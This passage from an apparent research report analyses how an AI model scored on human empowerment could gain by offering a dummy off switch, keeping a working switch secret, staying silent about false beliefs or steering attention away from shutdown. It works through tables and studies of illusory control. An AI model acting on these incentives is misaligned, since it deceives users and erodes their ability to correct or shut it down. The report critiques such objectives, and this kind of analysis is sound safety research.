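| A working switch she knows about | 3 | ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.50 | 5.50 |

With either switch, she starts with the full 3 bits and presses it with probability 1/4, as before. A real shutdown leaves her 1 bit in the second period. If the switch is a dummy, nothing happens and she realises that it doesn't work. Pressing it again would be the same as doing nothing, so she has seven distinct results left, or 2.81 bits. The assistant therefore loses 0.19 bits if she discovers the dummy, compared with 2 bits if the shutdown is real.

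The honest switch scores lowest, below having no switch. A working switch that the assistant keeps secret also scores 5.61, because she believes she has only seven actions.

The dummy switch scores higher than the honest one whenever there is any chance that she will press, not just when that chance is 1/4. If she presses with probability u, the dummy scores 6 − 0.19u and the honest switch 6 − 2u. The honest switch beats having no switch only if u is below about 19%. An assistant could raise the dummy's score to 6 by convincing her that the failed press was a glitch and the switch would work next time, which would keep the full 3 bits in the second period.

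These calculations leave out any wider loss of trust. A person who discovers a dummy switch might also start to doubt that the assistant will carry out the six tasks. The dummy would score worse than no switch only if this doubt reduced her believed control in the second period to below 1.46 bits, and worse than an honest switch only if it reduced it to below 1 bit.

### When an illusion is the cheaper option

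New York's pedestrian buttons are an example of a cheap illusion of control. Global News reports that the city left them in place because removing them would have cost too much. Maintaining the false impression cost nothing, so it could persist without anyone setting out to deceive pedestrians.

Beliefs can be hard to change. When Hsu and colleagues gave people a dummy slider for a social media feed, only 28% used it, and using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control only from 8% to 12%. Real control can also be easy to provide, especially in software, where granting someone a permission may take one line of code. The incentive to deceive is strongest where real control is hard to provide, where it is impossible (as with Brooks's code-breaking), or where providing it would lower the assistant's own later score (as with the off switch).

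How often the assistant chooses the illusion depends on how strongly it optimises. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one, partly because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets the strength of optimisation. With the scores in the table, this rule selects the dummy switch 88% of the time and the honest switch 4% when β is 10. Weaker optimisation makes the dummy switch less frequent, but it remains the most likely choice. When β is 1, the rule selects it 40% of the time and the honest switch 29%.

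### Will she find out?

The best reply to the argument is that people try their controls and notice when they don't work. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* examined YouTube's tools for rejecting recommendations with 22,722 volunteers. Asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the "Dislike" button 12% and the "Not interested" button 11%. People had already noticed by trial and error that the tools did little. If anything, they were too pessimistic, since they felt the tools changed nothing.

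Trying a control does not always reveal whether it works. A pedestrian who pushes a dead button still gets a walk signal eventually. To discover that the button is dead, she would have to compare her waits with and without pushing it, which hardly anyone does. People may also blame themselves when a control doesn't work. In *The Illusion of Control*, a study of feed settings that were hard to check, users often took responsibility for unexpected results, even if the setting worked at random.

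The reply is weakest for controls that people rarely or never try. If someone uses a control on one day in four, a dummy has about a 6% chance of going untested for ten days. If they would use it on only one day in a thousand, the dummy has a 69% chance of going untested for a whole year. Emergency stops are among these rarely used controls. Testing one interrupts the work, so a person may first learn that theirs is a dummy when they need it.

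When a control is used this rarely, a dummy barely outscores a working one. In the off-switch example, the gap shrinks to 0.002 bits if she presses the switch with probability 1/1000. But the assistant still has no good reason, based on the score, to pay for a working switch, so even a small saving would lead it to choose the dummy.

Tests also fail when the assistant supplies the results. Mozilla's volunteers could see which videos came up, but Brooks could not check whether anyone at OpenAI had received a report. When an assistant sends messages, moves money or changes settings for someone, it will often be that person's only way of knowing whether it did. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI systems may have an incentive to output plausible falsehoods when the user is unlikely to catch them.

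People may also check less over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power over events as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own outputs drive how fast that happens. If an assistant's everyday controls worked perfectly, users would also come to trust the controls nobody had tested.

The reply does hold where tests are frequent, easy and independent of the assistant. A driver would soon notice that a steering wheel didn't work. Even an occasional outside check can work. Brooks gave up his false belief after about three weeks with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

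Even then, the score may fall slowly. Suppose the person in case A presses the dead buttons one after another and treats each failure as a separate fault. After the first failure she still expects four different results, because she now expects "nothing" from that button instead of its light, so her believed capacity stays at 2 bits. With each further failure it falls, to 1.585, then 1, then 0. If she guessed straight away that the power was off, it would fall to 0 after one press.

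### Respect for her own view

One argument for targeting believed control is that a person's own view of her options deserves respect. She often knows things about her life that an assistant does not. The assistant can only estimate her actual control, and if it overrode her judgement whenever they disagreed, it would be presumptuous and sometimes wrong.

These are good reasons for the assistant to listen to her and to be slow to assume that she is mistaken, but they don't justify a target that rewards it for changing her view. Respecting her judgement means letting her form it from the evidence, and an assistant that fakes the evidence replaces her judgement with its own choice of what she should believe. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction. It holds that technology can change what people do, and even erode their skills, without disempowering them, whereas false beliefs do disempower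 them.

A different defence is that people sometimes welcome an illusion. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) argues that researchers have focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored deception that benefits both the user and the developer. Hsu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of participants accepted placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% said it was never acceptable. They consider dummy feed controls rarely ethical, but imagine an exception in which a platform might quietly ignore requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, because the user would endorse the plan to protect their own health.

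Asking whether a person would agree in advance to a dummy control is a reasonable test, and some dummies may pass it. A player might agree to fake power-ups that make a game more fun, but hardly anyone would agree to a fake emergency stop. Subjective empowerment includes no term for whether the person would agree, so both kinds of dummy can raise the score.

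## What studies show about felt and real control

An objective based on believed control rewards illusions only if people can feel in control of things they do not control. Psychologists have tested for this illusion since the 1970s, mostly using lotteries and buttons that may or may not turn on a light. More recently, researchers have asked chatbot users how much control they feel and searched their conversations for false beliefs. These studies used ratings, prices, bets or transcripts rather than measuring capacity in bits, so they provide only indirect evidence about believed capacity.

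### Choosing a lottery ticket

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the effect in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), and the feed-settings study later used the same title. She defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment, in which office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. 27 buyers chose their own ticket, and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. The prize was the $53 collected, so a ticket was worth $1 on average. If the choosers set their price purely by their chance of winning, they must have thought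 that chance was about 16%, when it was under 2%.

But the people who chose their tickets may have had other reasons. The tickets showed football players, so they may have liked their ticket more, or they may have expected to regret selling it if it won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) raise both possibilities in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, people who picked their own lottery numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who received random ones.

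Another of their experiments compared illusory with actual control and found that choosing raised people's confidence only when it really helped. Each of 796 participants could bet up to 50 cents on one of six numbers. When every number had the same 35% chance of winning, those who chose their number and those who didn't both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, the choosers bet 25 cents on average and the others 20.

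People who chose their own box from several identical ones gave slightly higher estimates of their chance of winning the prize. With three boxes, they estimated 35.6% on average, against 32.1% for people who had no choice. Klusowski and colleagues traced this difference to beliefs that some people already held. For example, someone who thinks the middle box is luckier will pick it if she can, and then rate her own box highly.

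So choosing does not seem to create an illusion of control, but a minority of people start out with one. Among participants who rated every box, 16% to 27% thought some boxes were more likely to win than others. Someone who thinks one box has a 50% chance of winning and another has a 25% chance believes her choice affects whether she wins. The channel capacity she perceives from her choice to the outcome is about 0.05 bits, but the real capacity is zero.

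Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they defend Langer's broader idea that features of games of skill can make chance look controllable. In another of her experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap their tickets for tickets in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Klusowski and colleagues did not test this kind of involvement, though fear of regret could also explain some of the difference.

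### Judging what a button does

Other experiments ask people directly what their actions do, which is closer to the beliefs in the empowerment formula. The usual measure of real control in this research is the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome:

ΔP = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action)

If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not someone presses a button, ΔP is zero, and so is the channel capacity. If it comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, ΔP is 0.5, but the capacity is only 0.19 bits.

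In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had depressed and non-depressed students press a button or leave it alone, watch for a green light, and estimate how much control they had over the light. Non-depressed students overestimated their control when the light was unrelated to their presses but came on often or was something they wanted. They underestimated their control when they actually controlled an outcome they did not want. Depressed students were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments, a result that became known as depressive realism.

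Depressive realism has held up poorly. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco in which depressed people overestimated their control by 0.53 standard deviations and non-depressed people by 0.60. In 2022, Dev and colleagues tried to repeat the original finding with 248 people online and 134 students (*New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, Neuroscience News). According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the online sample, while symptoms predicted no particular bias among the students. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings.

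The overestimation itself is much better supported. As *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* explains, people's judgements respond to small changes in ΔP, so felt control broadly follows real control. But when ΔP is zero, people still report at least moderate control if the outcome is frequent, while their judgements are closer to zero if it is rare. In a dissertation on clinical depression, Cobbs found that participants overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. They seemed to judge their control by how often they succeeded.

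Someone who presses more often will see more lights come on just after a press by coincidence. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, this gives people who press more a stronger illusion of control, and depressed participants may have seemed realistic because they pressed less.

These results suggest that an assistant could inflate its user's sense of control without making false statements or staging feedback. If it makes good outcomes frequent, the user will tend to feel in control, even if her instructions make no difference. Prompting her to give more instructions could strengthen the effect. However, people who underestimate their control would feel more of it if the assistant told them the truth.

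Some apparent illusions of control may be correct judgments. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes work by Msetfi and colleagues in which the original pattern appeared only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long. During the gaps, nobody could press and the light never came on. Suppose the light comes on in 75% of trials whether or not the participant presses, and the participant counts the gaps as extra occasions without a press, equal in number to the trials without a press. The light then follows "no press" only 37.5% of the time, and ΔP is 0.375 instead of zero. The participant and the experimenter reach different results because they count different moments, not because either is wrong about when the light came on.

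### The benefits of feeling in control

Feeling in control can help people even when they don't use that control. Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer had people work during bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. Some participants had a button they believed would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them to avoid using it if they could. Afterwards, those who had a button but didn't press it persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading errors than those without one, although both groups had heard the same noise. Some other early experiments on control over unpleasant events found no benefit.

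Clark and Wohl describe a similar result in patients with panic disorder, who can become very anxious when they breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide. Some patients had a dial that supposedly reduced the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, but these patients reported less anxiety and fewer panic symptoms. Langer and others also found that illusory beliefs about control improved well-being in people who had lost control over parts of their lives through illness, grief or old age.

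The best argument for giving felt control some weight in an assistant's objective is that people benefit from knowing their options. If two assistants leave a person with the same real options but only one makes her aware of them, she is better off with that one. She can use the options she knows about, and she may also be calmer and more persistent. A measure of real capacity would give both assistants the same score.

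The case for illusions of control is weaker. In the noise experiment, a working button would have helped as much as a dummy, because the people who benefited never pressed it. A dummy has an advantage only where real control is impossible or hard to provide, as it may be for a patient who has to breathe the enriched air. It can also do harm if people use it instead of something that works.

Gambling shows how large that harm can be. Some slot machines have a "stopper" button that brakes the reels, although the machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin. Clark and Wohl report that many gamblers feel a compelling sense of agency when they win after using it. People with stronger illusions of control are also more likely to have gambling problems. This correlation does not prove that the illusions cause the problems, but a person who thinks she can influence a losing game has an extra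 reason to keep playing.

### Satisfied users who do not feel in control

People can be satisfied with an AI assistant without feeling in control of it. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily. On five-point scales, their satisfaction averaged 4.22 and their sense of control 3.33. The average gap between a person's two scores was 0.72 times the standard deviation of those gaps (d = 0.72). Most (83%) agreed that chatbots helped them with their tasks, but only 45% agreed that they felt in control.

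The size of the gap deserves some caution because Pyae measured control with a single question, recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities, and compared answers to differently worded questions. The correlation of 0.32 between satisfaction and felt control is more informative. Satisfaction accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in felt control, so a developer who trains an assistant on satisfaction is not training it on felt control, even approximately.

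The survey also can't show whether the users were right, because Pyae did not measure how much control they had. Their answers do suggest what might produce the feeling of control. People who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong tended to feel more in control (r = 0.30), but double-checking its answers had no detectable link to that feeling (r = 0.06). Pyae suspects that users' corrections lack a visible and lasting effect.

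AI assistants often don't correct users' mistakes. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on six kinds of support for human agency, with 500 simulated messages for each kind. In the test on correcting misinformation, the simulated user sends a paragraph of factual claims, one of them false, and makes no specific request. Another language model marks the reply out of ten, and the final score is the percentage of available points.

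The average score was 30.7%. Models from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI averaged 34% to 35%, while Meta's averaged 26% and Google's 22%. A typical reply neither mentioned the false statement nor repeated it as true. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

Replies could lose points for lesser faults, so the 30.7% score is not the share of errors that the models corrected. The false statements also covered general facts rather than the effects of the user's own actions. The result still matters for believed control because if a person already thinks that a button works when it does nothing, an assistant whose score depends on that belief can preserve it by staying silent.

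### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?*, in which researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Its definition of disempowerment covers false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically a person's own, and actions that do not fit her values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-step scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's.

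Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, they occurred at these rates:

| Potential for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

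Only some of this concerns control. A false belief about a partner's motives counts towards the first row, although it doesn't concern what the user can do. But in one group of severe cases, users claimed to be prophets or to have supernatural abilities, and Claude told them they were right. These cases closely resemble Allan Brooks's. Claude most often could have distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and it rarely made things up outright.

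The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of harm. When the transcript showed that harm had probably occurred, approval fell below average if users had adopted value judgements or taken actions that were not their own. These users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above average if users had come to believe something false, and in some cases acted on it.

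One would expect that difference if users gave lower ratings only for harms they noticed. A person who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but a person with a false belief thinks she has learned something. But the evidence is observational. Users who leave ratings are not typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply.

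The same study tested whether optimising for approval makes disempowering replies more common. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. They then generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies, which amounts to stronger optimisation, did not much change the share of picks that were disempowering.

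This is some evidence against the idea that any optimisation for what people like will quickly produce illusions. But Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, and a target based only on believed control would not favour honesty or harmlessness. None of these studies trained an assistant to raise people's sense of control and observed what it did. Such an experiment would need user controls that the assistant could either repair or just say it had repaired, with separate records of what users believed and what the controls did.

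## Why a target of real control can reward hiding options

The obvious way to prevent illusions of control is to score an assistant on what the person's actions actually do. The assistant then gets no credit for a control panel that does nothing, whatever the person believes about it, and a dummy off switch scores no higher than no switch.

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that a safe AI could simply empower people, without needing a detailed model of human values. In an online discussion, a critic objected that people often give up options for safety, such as by putting a fence at the top of the stairs. Cannell replied that the fence protects empowerment, since death or disability would take away far more options than the fence does. He added that the AI has to calculate a person's empowerment using its own model of the world, not the person's, because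 a child may not understand what the fence is for.

This is a good argument against relying on the child's beliefs, but the fence scores well only because the assistant predicts that she would fall without it. The fence's immediate effect is just to reduce the places she can reach.

A gate could replace the fence, and the child could open it if somebody showed her how the latch works. The stairs count towards her real capacity because some movement of her hands would open the latch. She doesn't know the movement, so the assistant predicts no fall. The gate therefore scores higher than either the fence or the open stairs, but only as long as nobody explains the latch. Few people would mind keeping this from a toddler, but the same reasoning applies to explaining an assistant's off switch to the adult who uses it.

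### Ignorance costs nothing

In case B of the four-button panel, all four buttons work, but the person thinks three of them don't. Her real capacity is 2 bits. If the assistant tells her that those three work, she can operate four devices on purpose instead of one, but her real capacity stays at 2 bits, so the assistant gets the same reward as if it had said nothing.

This follows from the formula, which takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including pressing buttons she thinks do nothing. *Active Inference* calls this the "free choice assumption". The maximum also includes actions she could find only by luck. If a safe has a six-digit code, she has one bit of control over its door whether she knows the code or would have to guess it from a million possibilities.

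Cannell gives a more extreme example. Anyone with an internet connection could type a fairly short sequence of characters that would give them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Judged by channel capacity alone, that money is as much theirs as the money in their bank account. He proposes counting only the states a person could feasibly reach, given a realistic model of what they can work out. He expects developers to solve this problem in any case, because a powerful AI would need the same correction to plan for itself.

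That expectation is less reassuring for an assistant. An AI that overestimates its own options will make plans that fail, which gives its developers a reason to fix the error. If an assistant overestimates a person's options, its score goes up, and the plans that fail are the person's rather than its own.

A commenter on Cannell's post imagined a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would lead to a different future, so her capacity would be enormous, but she would have no idea what she was choosing.

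The measure does penalise the assistant's own ignorance. Salge and Polani explain that uncertainty about the result of an action lowers computed empowerment, whether the world is unpredictable or the robot's model is poor. A robot that doesn't know what a button does will therefore count the button for less when it computes the human's empowerment. This gives the robot a reason to find out what the button does, but not to tell the human.

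Their proposal relies on the human to discover the robot's consistent responses herself and use them as simple commands. But the robot earns the full score as soon as its responses are consistent, before she has learned any of them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give their robot a reason to tell the human what each command does, but only by replacing capacity with a measure that depends on what the human knows.

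Indifference is a fairly mild fault. The assistant would still answer a direct question, and a small extra reward for explaining things would be enough to make it volunteer information. That reward would have to be much larger if telling her reduced the assistant's other rewards.

### From indifference to a motive

An agent that maximises its own empowerment can safely acquire dangerous options, because it also decides whether to use them. This is why Salge and Polani's agent will stand at the edge of a cliff and not jump. Salge and Polani add that if the agent's movements are unreliable, it will keep some distance from the edge, since it might fall by accident.

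An assistant that maximises someone else's empowerment is always in a similar position to the unreliable agent. It is scored on the person's options, but she decides whether to use them. If she uses one that leaves her with fewer options, the assistant's later score falls.

Two features of an objective turn this into a motive to hide things: it counts capacity in future periods, and it predicts what the person will do. Ji and colleagues define a policy with the first feature, which maximises the sum of potential empowerment over all the states an agent will visit. For an assistant, the corresponding score is

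Score = Σₜ γᵗ × E[C(sₜ)]

Here C(sₜ) is the person's real capacity in the state at time t, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later periods count. E averages over the states the assistant expects, given how it predicts she will behave.

The formula uses two incompatible assumptions about the person. Inside C, she is free to do anything, so an option counts in full even if she has never heard of it. Inside E, she does what the assistant predicts, and she will not use an option she doesn't know about. Hiding an option therefore keeps its contribution to C while preventing any loss of later capacity from her using it. If telling her would lead her to use it with probability u, and using it would lower later capacity by d bits, then hiding it gains u × d bits when γ is 1.

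Simulated agents have behaved differently depending on which actions they predicted a person would take. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion tried to preserve its own empowerment. The human player could kill the companion with an arrow, and the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so it avoided standing where the player could shoot it. When the designers changed only this prediction, so that the companion assumed the player would not shoot, it became less inclined to flee, even though the player still could shoot.

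An experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell summarises, comes closer to the case of an assistant. Their assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within reach of another agent, the leader, in a grid world. The leader could get a high reward at the end of a narrow tunnel, but would have fewer options on the way. When the assistant planned only a short distance ahead, it blocked the leader from entering the tunnel. With a longer planning horizon, it got out of the way. An assistant that talks to people could keep someone from taking such an option less conspicuously, by not mentioning it.

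### Scoring the off switch by real control

In the off-switch example, a period is worth 3 bits with the assistant on and 1 bit with it off. The person switches it off in the first period with probability 1/4 if she knows she can, and never if she doesn't. The real-control scores below are this report's own calculations and give both periods equal weight. The last column repeats the believed-control scores for comparison.

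| What she has | Real capacity, first period + second period | Real control (bits) | Believed control (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working switch she doesn't know about | 3 + 3 | 6 | 5.61 |
| No switch | log₂ 7 + log₂ 7 | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| A dummy switch she believes in | log₂ 7 + log₂ 7 | 5.61 | 5.95 |
| A working switch she knows about | 3 + (¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1) | 5.50 | 5.50 |

Real control removes the reward for the dummy. But the secret switch now comes first, and the honest one is still last.

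The honest switch comes last in both columns because each measure adds up capacity along the path the assistant expects, and a real shutdown lowers either total by 2 bits. An assistant can avoid that loss by giving her a switch that doesn't work or by not telling her about one that does. Averaging the two measures doesn't help, because the honest switch comes last under any weighting.

Cannell told one critic that an AI seeking to empower someone would also seek to give her power over the AI itself. The example shows how this could be true and still not help her. The assistant has a good reason to keep the switch working, since the switch adds 0.39 bits over the two periods, and an equally good reason not to tell her about it.

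Changing the numbers reduces the penalty for openness but rarely makes openness the better choice. If she presses a switch she knows about with probability u, and a switched-off period is worth v bits, telling her about the switch scores 6 − u × (3 − v), while hiding it always scores 6.

| Chance that she presses a known switch | Switched-off period worth 1 bit | Worth 2 bits | Worth 3 bits | Worth 4 bits |
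|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.98 | 5.99 | 6 | 6.01 |
| 10% | 5.80 | 5.90 | 6 | 6.10 |
| 25% | 5.50 | 5.75 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6 | 6.50 |

Openness scores best only in the last column, where she has more control without the assistant than with it. It scores higher than having no switch wherever the entry is above 5.61.

So the assistant would tell her about the switch only if it calculated that she was better off without it. That defeats much of the purpose of an off switch, which people need most when the assistant's own assessment is wrong. Using capacity as the measure makes this worse, because some of the faults that would lead her to press the switch don't lower capacity. The period would still score 3 bits if the assistant did the wrong one of the six tasks every time she asked, as with the miswired panel in case C.

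Cannell argues that an AI that starts with the right goal does not need to accept correction, and that human empowerment may be that goal. The advice to use the assistant's better model is sound for the child on the stairs because an adult's model of stairs is better than the child's, but an assistant's model of its own faults may not be better than the human's.

A longer horizon strengthens the motive to hide the switch if the shutdown is permanent. Over ten periods, with the same 1/4 chance of pressing in the first period only, the secret switch scores 30 bits, no switch 28.07 and the honest switch 25.5. The advantage of secrecy grows from 0.5 bits to 4.5. A designer could remove the motive by making the assistant ignore the future, but the assistant would then have no reason to put up the fence either.

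The assistant could avoid the problem in this example by calculating a single capacity at the start, counting each two-period sequence of events as one result, instead of adding up capacities along a predicted path. With a working switch, there are 7 × 8 sequences in which she leaves the assistant on in the first period and 2 in which she switches it off, so her capacity is log₂ 58, or 5.86 bits. Without a switch, it is log₂ 49, or 5.61 bits. Neither figure depends on what she is likely to do, so the assistant gains by keeping the switch but gains nothing by telling her about it or hiding it.

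Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score only the current state in this way, but they note that a deployed objective would sum scores over the states the robot's policy visits. Deployed assistants act repeatedly, so the summed version, which can reward hiding options, is probably more realistic.

### Which options the assistant would advertise

An assistant of this kind would still disclose some options. Suppose one of the six tasks is to set up a new tool, which would raise her control in the second period from 3 bits to 4. If telling her about the tool gives a 1/4 chance that she sets it up, telling her adds 0.25 bits on average. Telling her about the off switch loses 0.5 bits. The assistant would therefore recommend the tool and not mention the switch, and she might reasonably find it helpful and forthcoming.

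More generally, the assistant would advertise options that lead to more options, such as saving money, learning a skill or giving it another permission. It would leave out options that use others up, such as spending the savings, closing an account or making a promise that is hard to break. Even if she already knows about the off switch, the assistant can still gain by drawing her attention elsewhere. It would gain 0.25 bits by reducing the chance that she presses the switch from 1/4 to 1/8.

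In a comment on Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner raised the general worry that an AI that only wants him to be powerful doesn't care what he wants to use the power for. He added that it would even oppose his using the power, because he might end up with less of it. Another commenter gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. Both groups accept having fewer options for a while because they want to commit themselves to something.

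Cannell largely accepts that long-term empowerment favours saving over spending, but he argues that many apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of empowerment for another. The submarine trip, for example, gives the tourist knowledge and a good story to tell friends. For sacrifices that don't fit this pattern, he suggests making the AI discount the future as people do, or combining empowerment with learned human values for short-term choices. The exchange argument works for the submarine, but it is hard to see what someone gets in exchange when she switches off an assistant she no longer wants. Learned values could cover that case, but the AI would again have to guess what people want, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

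Effective empowerment may seem to solve this problem because it depends on her actual behaviour. An option she never uses adds nothing to it, so the assistant gets no credit for a hidden button.

But effective empowerment rewards the assistant for making her behaviour more varied, whether or not that helps her. Suppose all four buttons on the panel work, and she wants light half the time and heat the other half. If she can read the labels, she always presses the right button, and her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant hides the labels and she presses the four buttons at random, her effective empowerment doubles to 2 bits, but she gets what she wants on only a quarter of her presses.

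Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain this by splitting the information in a person's behaviour into a part that reflects her goal and a part that her goal doesn't explain, such as exploration or mistakes. With the labels, the single bit is all about her goal. Without them, both bits are noise, which the measure counts the same as information about her goal. They call maximising this information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because the first requires randomness that the second avoids.

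The example works only if the person can't learn from earlier presses. Someone who used the panel every day would soon learn what the buttons do, and her behaviour would become predictable again. The incentive is more serious for decisions people make once or twice, such as choosing a pension or a medical treatment, because an assistant could raise its score by withholding the one fact that would settle the choice. Ellis and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it trains on finished programs, so the assistant can't increase its reward by making a programmer less predictable.

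Suppose she chooses evenly among her other actions and never uses the off switch in the second period. The secret switch then scores 5.61 bits of effective empowerment, and the honest one scores 5.27. But if she would press a known switch less than about 10% of the time, the honest switch scores higher, because an occasional press adds more variety than the shutdown takes away. The assistant would therefore hide the switch unless she would rarely use it.

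### If she finds out

One objection is that hiding options is risky. A person who discovers that her assistant hid an off switch from her may stop trusting it, and an assistant that plans ahead should take this into account.

Distrust alone does not lower her real capacity, though. Real capacity is calculated as if she were free to do anything, so the six tasks count in full even if she no longer dares to ask for them. The assistant's score falls only if she acts on her distrust in a way that reduces her later options. Suppose she might find the switch in the first period and, being angry, press it at once. Each 10% chance of this lowers the assistant's score by 0.2 bits, the same as a 10% chance of her pressing an honest switch. Secrecy is therefore the worse choice only if it makes her more likely to switch the assistant off than openness would. In the basic example, that requires a chance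 of discovery above 25%.

This makes the reply strongest for emergency switches. If she would press a known switch only once in a thousand periods, hiding it gains only 0.002 bits, and even a small chance of her finding out and getting angry outweighs that. The reply is weak for things people would do often if they knew how, such as turning off notifications or moving their data to a competitor.

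There is not yet good evidence on how likely people are to discover a hidden option or how they respond when they do. Schoeller and colleagues link trust in a technology to precise beliefs about how it will behave. If they are right, a hidden option does little damage to trust until the user finds it, because the assistant keeps behaving as she expects. Omissions are also easy to excuse, since an assistant that never mentioned one setting among hundreds has not obviously concealed anything.

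### Withholding for her own good

Another reply is that withholding options sometimes helps people. A long list of options can lead people to choose badly, which is why the robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* limits the length of its menus. Cannell points out that giving up future access to an addictive drug can increase a person's empowerment, because addiction takes away many other options. Someone who has asked her assistant not to mention online casinos would be right to complain if it did.

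These cases show that silence is sometimes the better choice, so the assistant shouldn't be required to mention everything. But they don't show that the score favors silence on the right occasions. The score can treat an online casino and the page for closing an account alike, since using either may leave her with fewer options later. She asked for silence only about the casino, and no term in the formula records what she asked for.

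*Who's in Charge?* takes the view that people have to discover their values for themselves. An assistant that leaves out every choice it expects to be bad for them also removes chances to do so. A person who has never heard that she could leave a job, a city or a service can't find out whether she would want to.

Age matters in Cannell's example for a related reason. Parents decide about the fence because the child can't yet judge the danger, and they expect to show her the latch when she can. The forward-looking score works similarly, since explaining the latch no longer lowers the score once the assistant predicts that she won't fall. By the same rule, telling an adult about an off switch no longer lowers the score once the assistant predicts that she won't press it.

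## Information measures that count what the person knows

A designer could try to write a formula that accounts for both what the buttons do, which believed capacity leaves out, and what the person knows about them, which real capacity leaves out. The formula still wouldn't depend on what the person wants.

The four-button panel is a quick test of such formulas. In case A, the person trusts all the buttons, but they are all dead. In case B, all the buttons work, but she thinks most of them are dead. In case C they are miswired, and in case D they work as labelled. She can operate four devices on purpose in D, one in B, and none in A or C, so a good measure should rank D first, B second, and A and C last.

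### Telling her the wiring

In 1958 Shannon worked out the capacity of a channel whose state varies and whose sender learns the state before transmitting. Information theorists call this knowledge side information. In a footnote to their 2005 definition of empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues note that knowing a channel's state may increase its capacity. They suggest a "context" variable that would summarise the state compactly, but do not develop the idea further.

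Suppose the wires in the earlier device with two buttons and two lamps are equally likely to run straight or crossed. If the person doesn't know which, each button lights the green lamp half the time, and her control is 0 bits. Once someone tells her the wiring, she can light whichever lamp she likes, and her control is 1 bit.

Shannon's formula gets this result by treating a rule for choosing a button, and not the button itself, as the signal sent:

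C = max over p(t) of I(T;Y)

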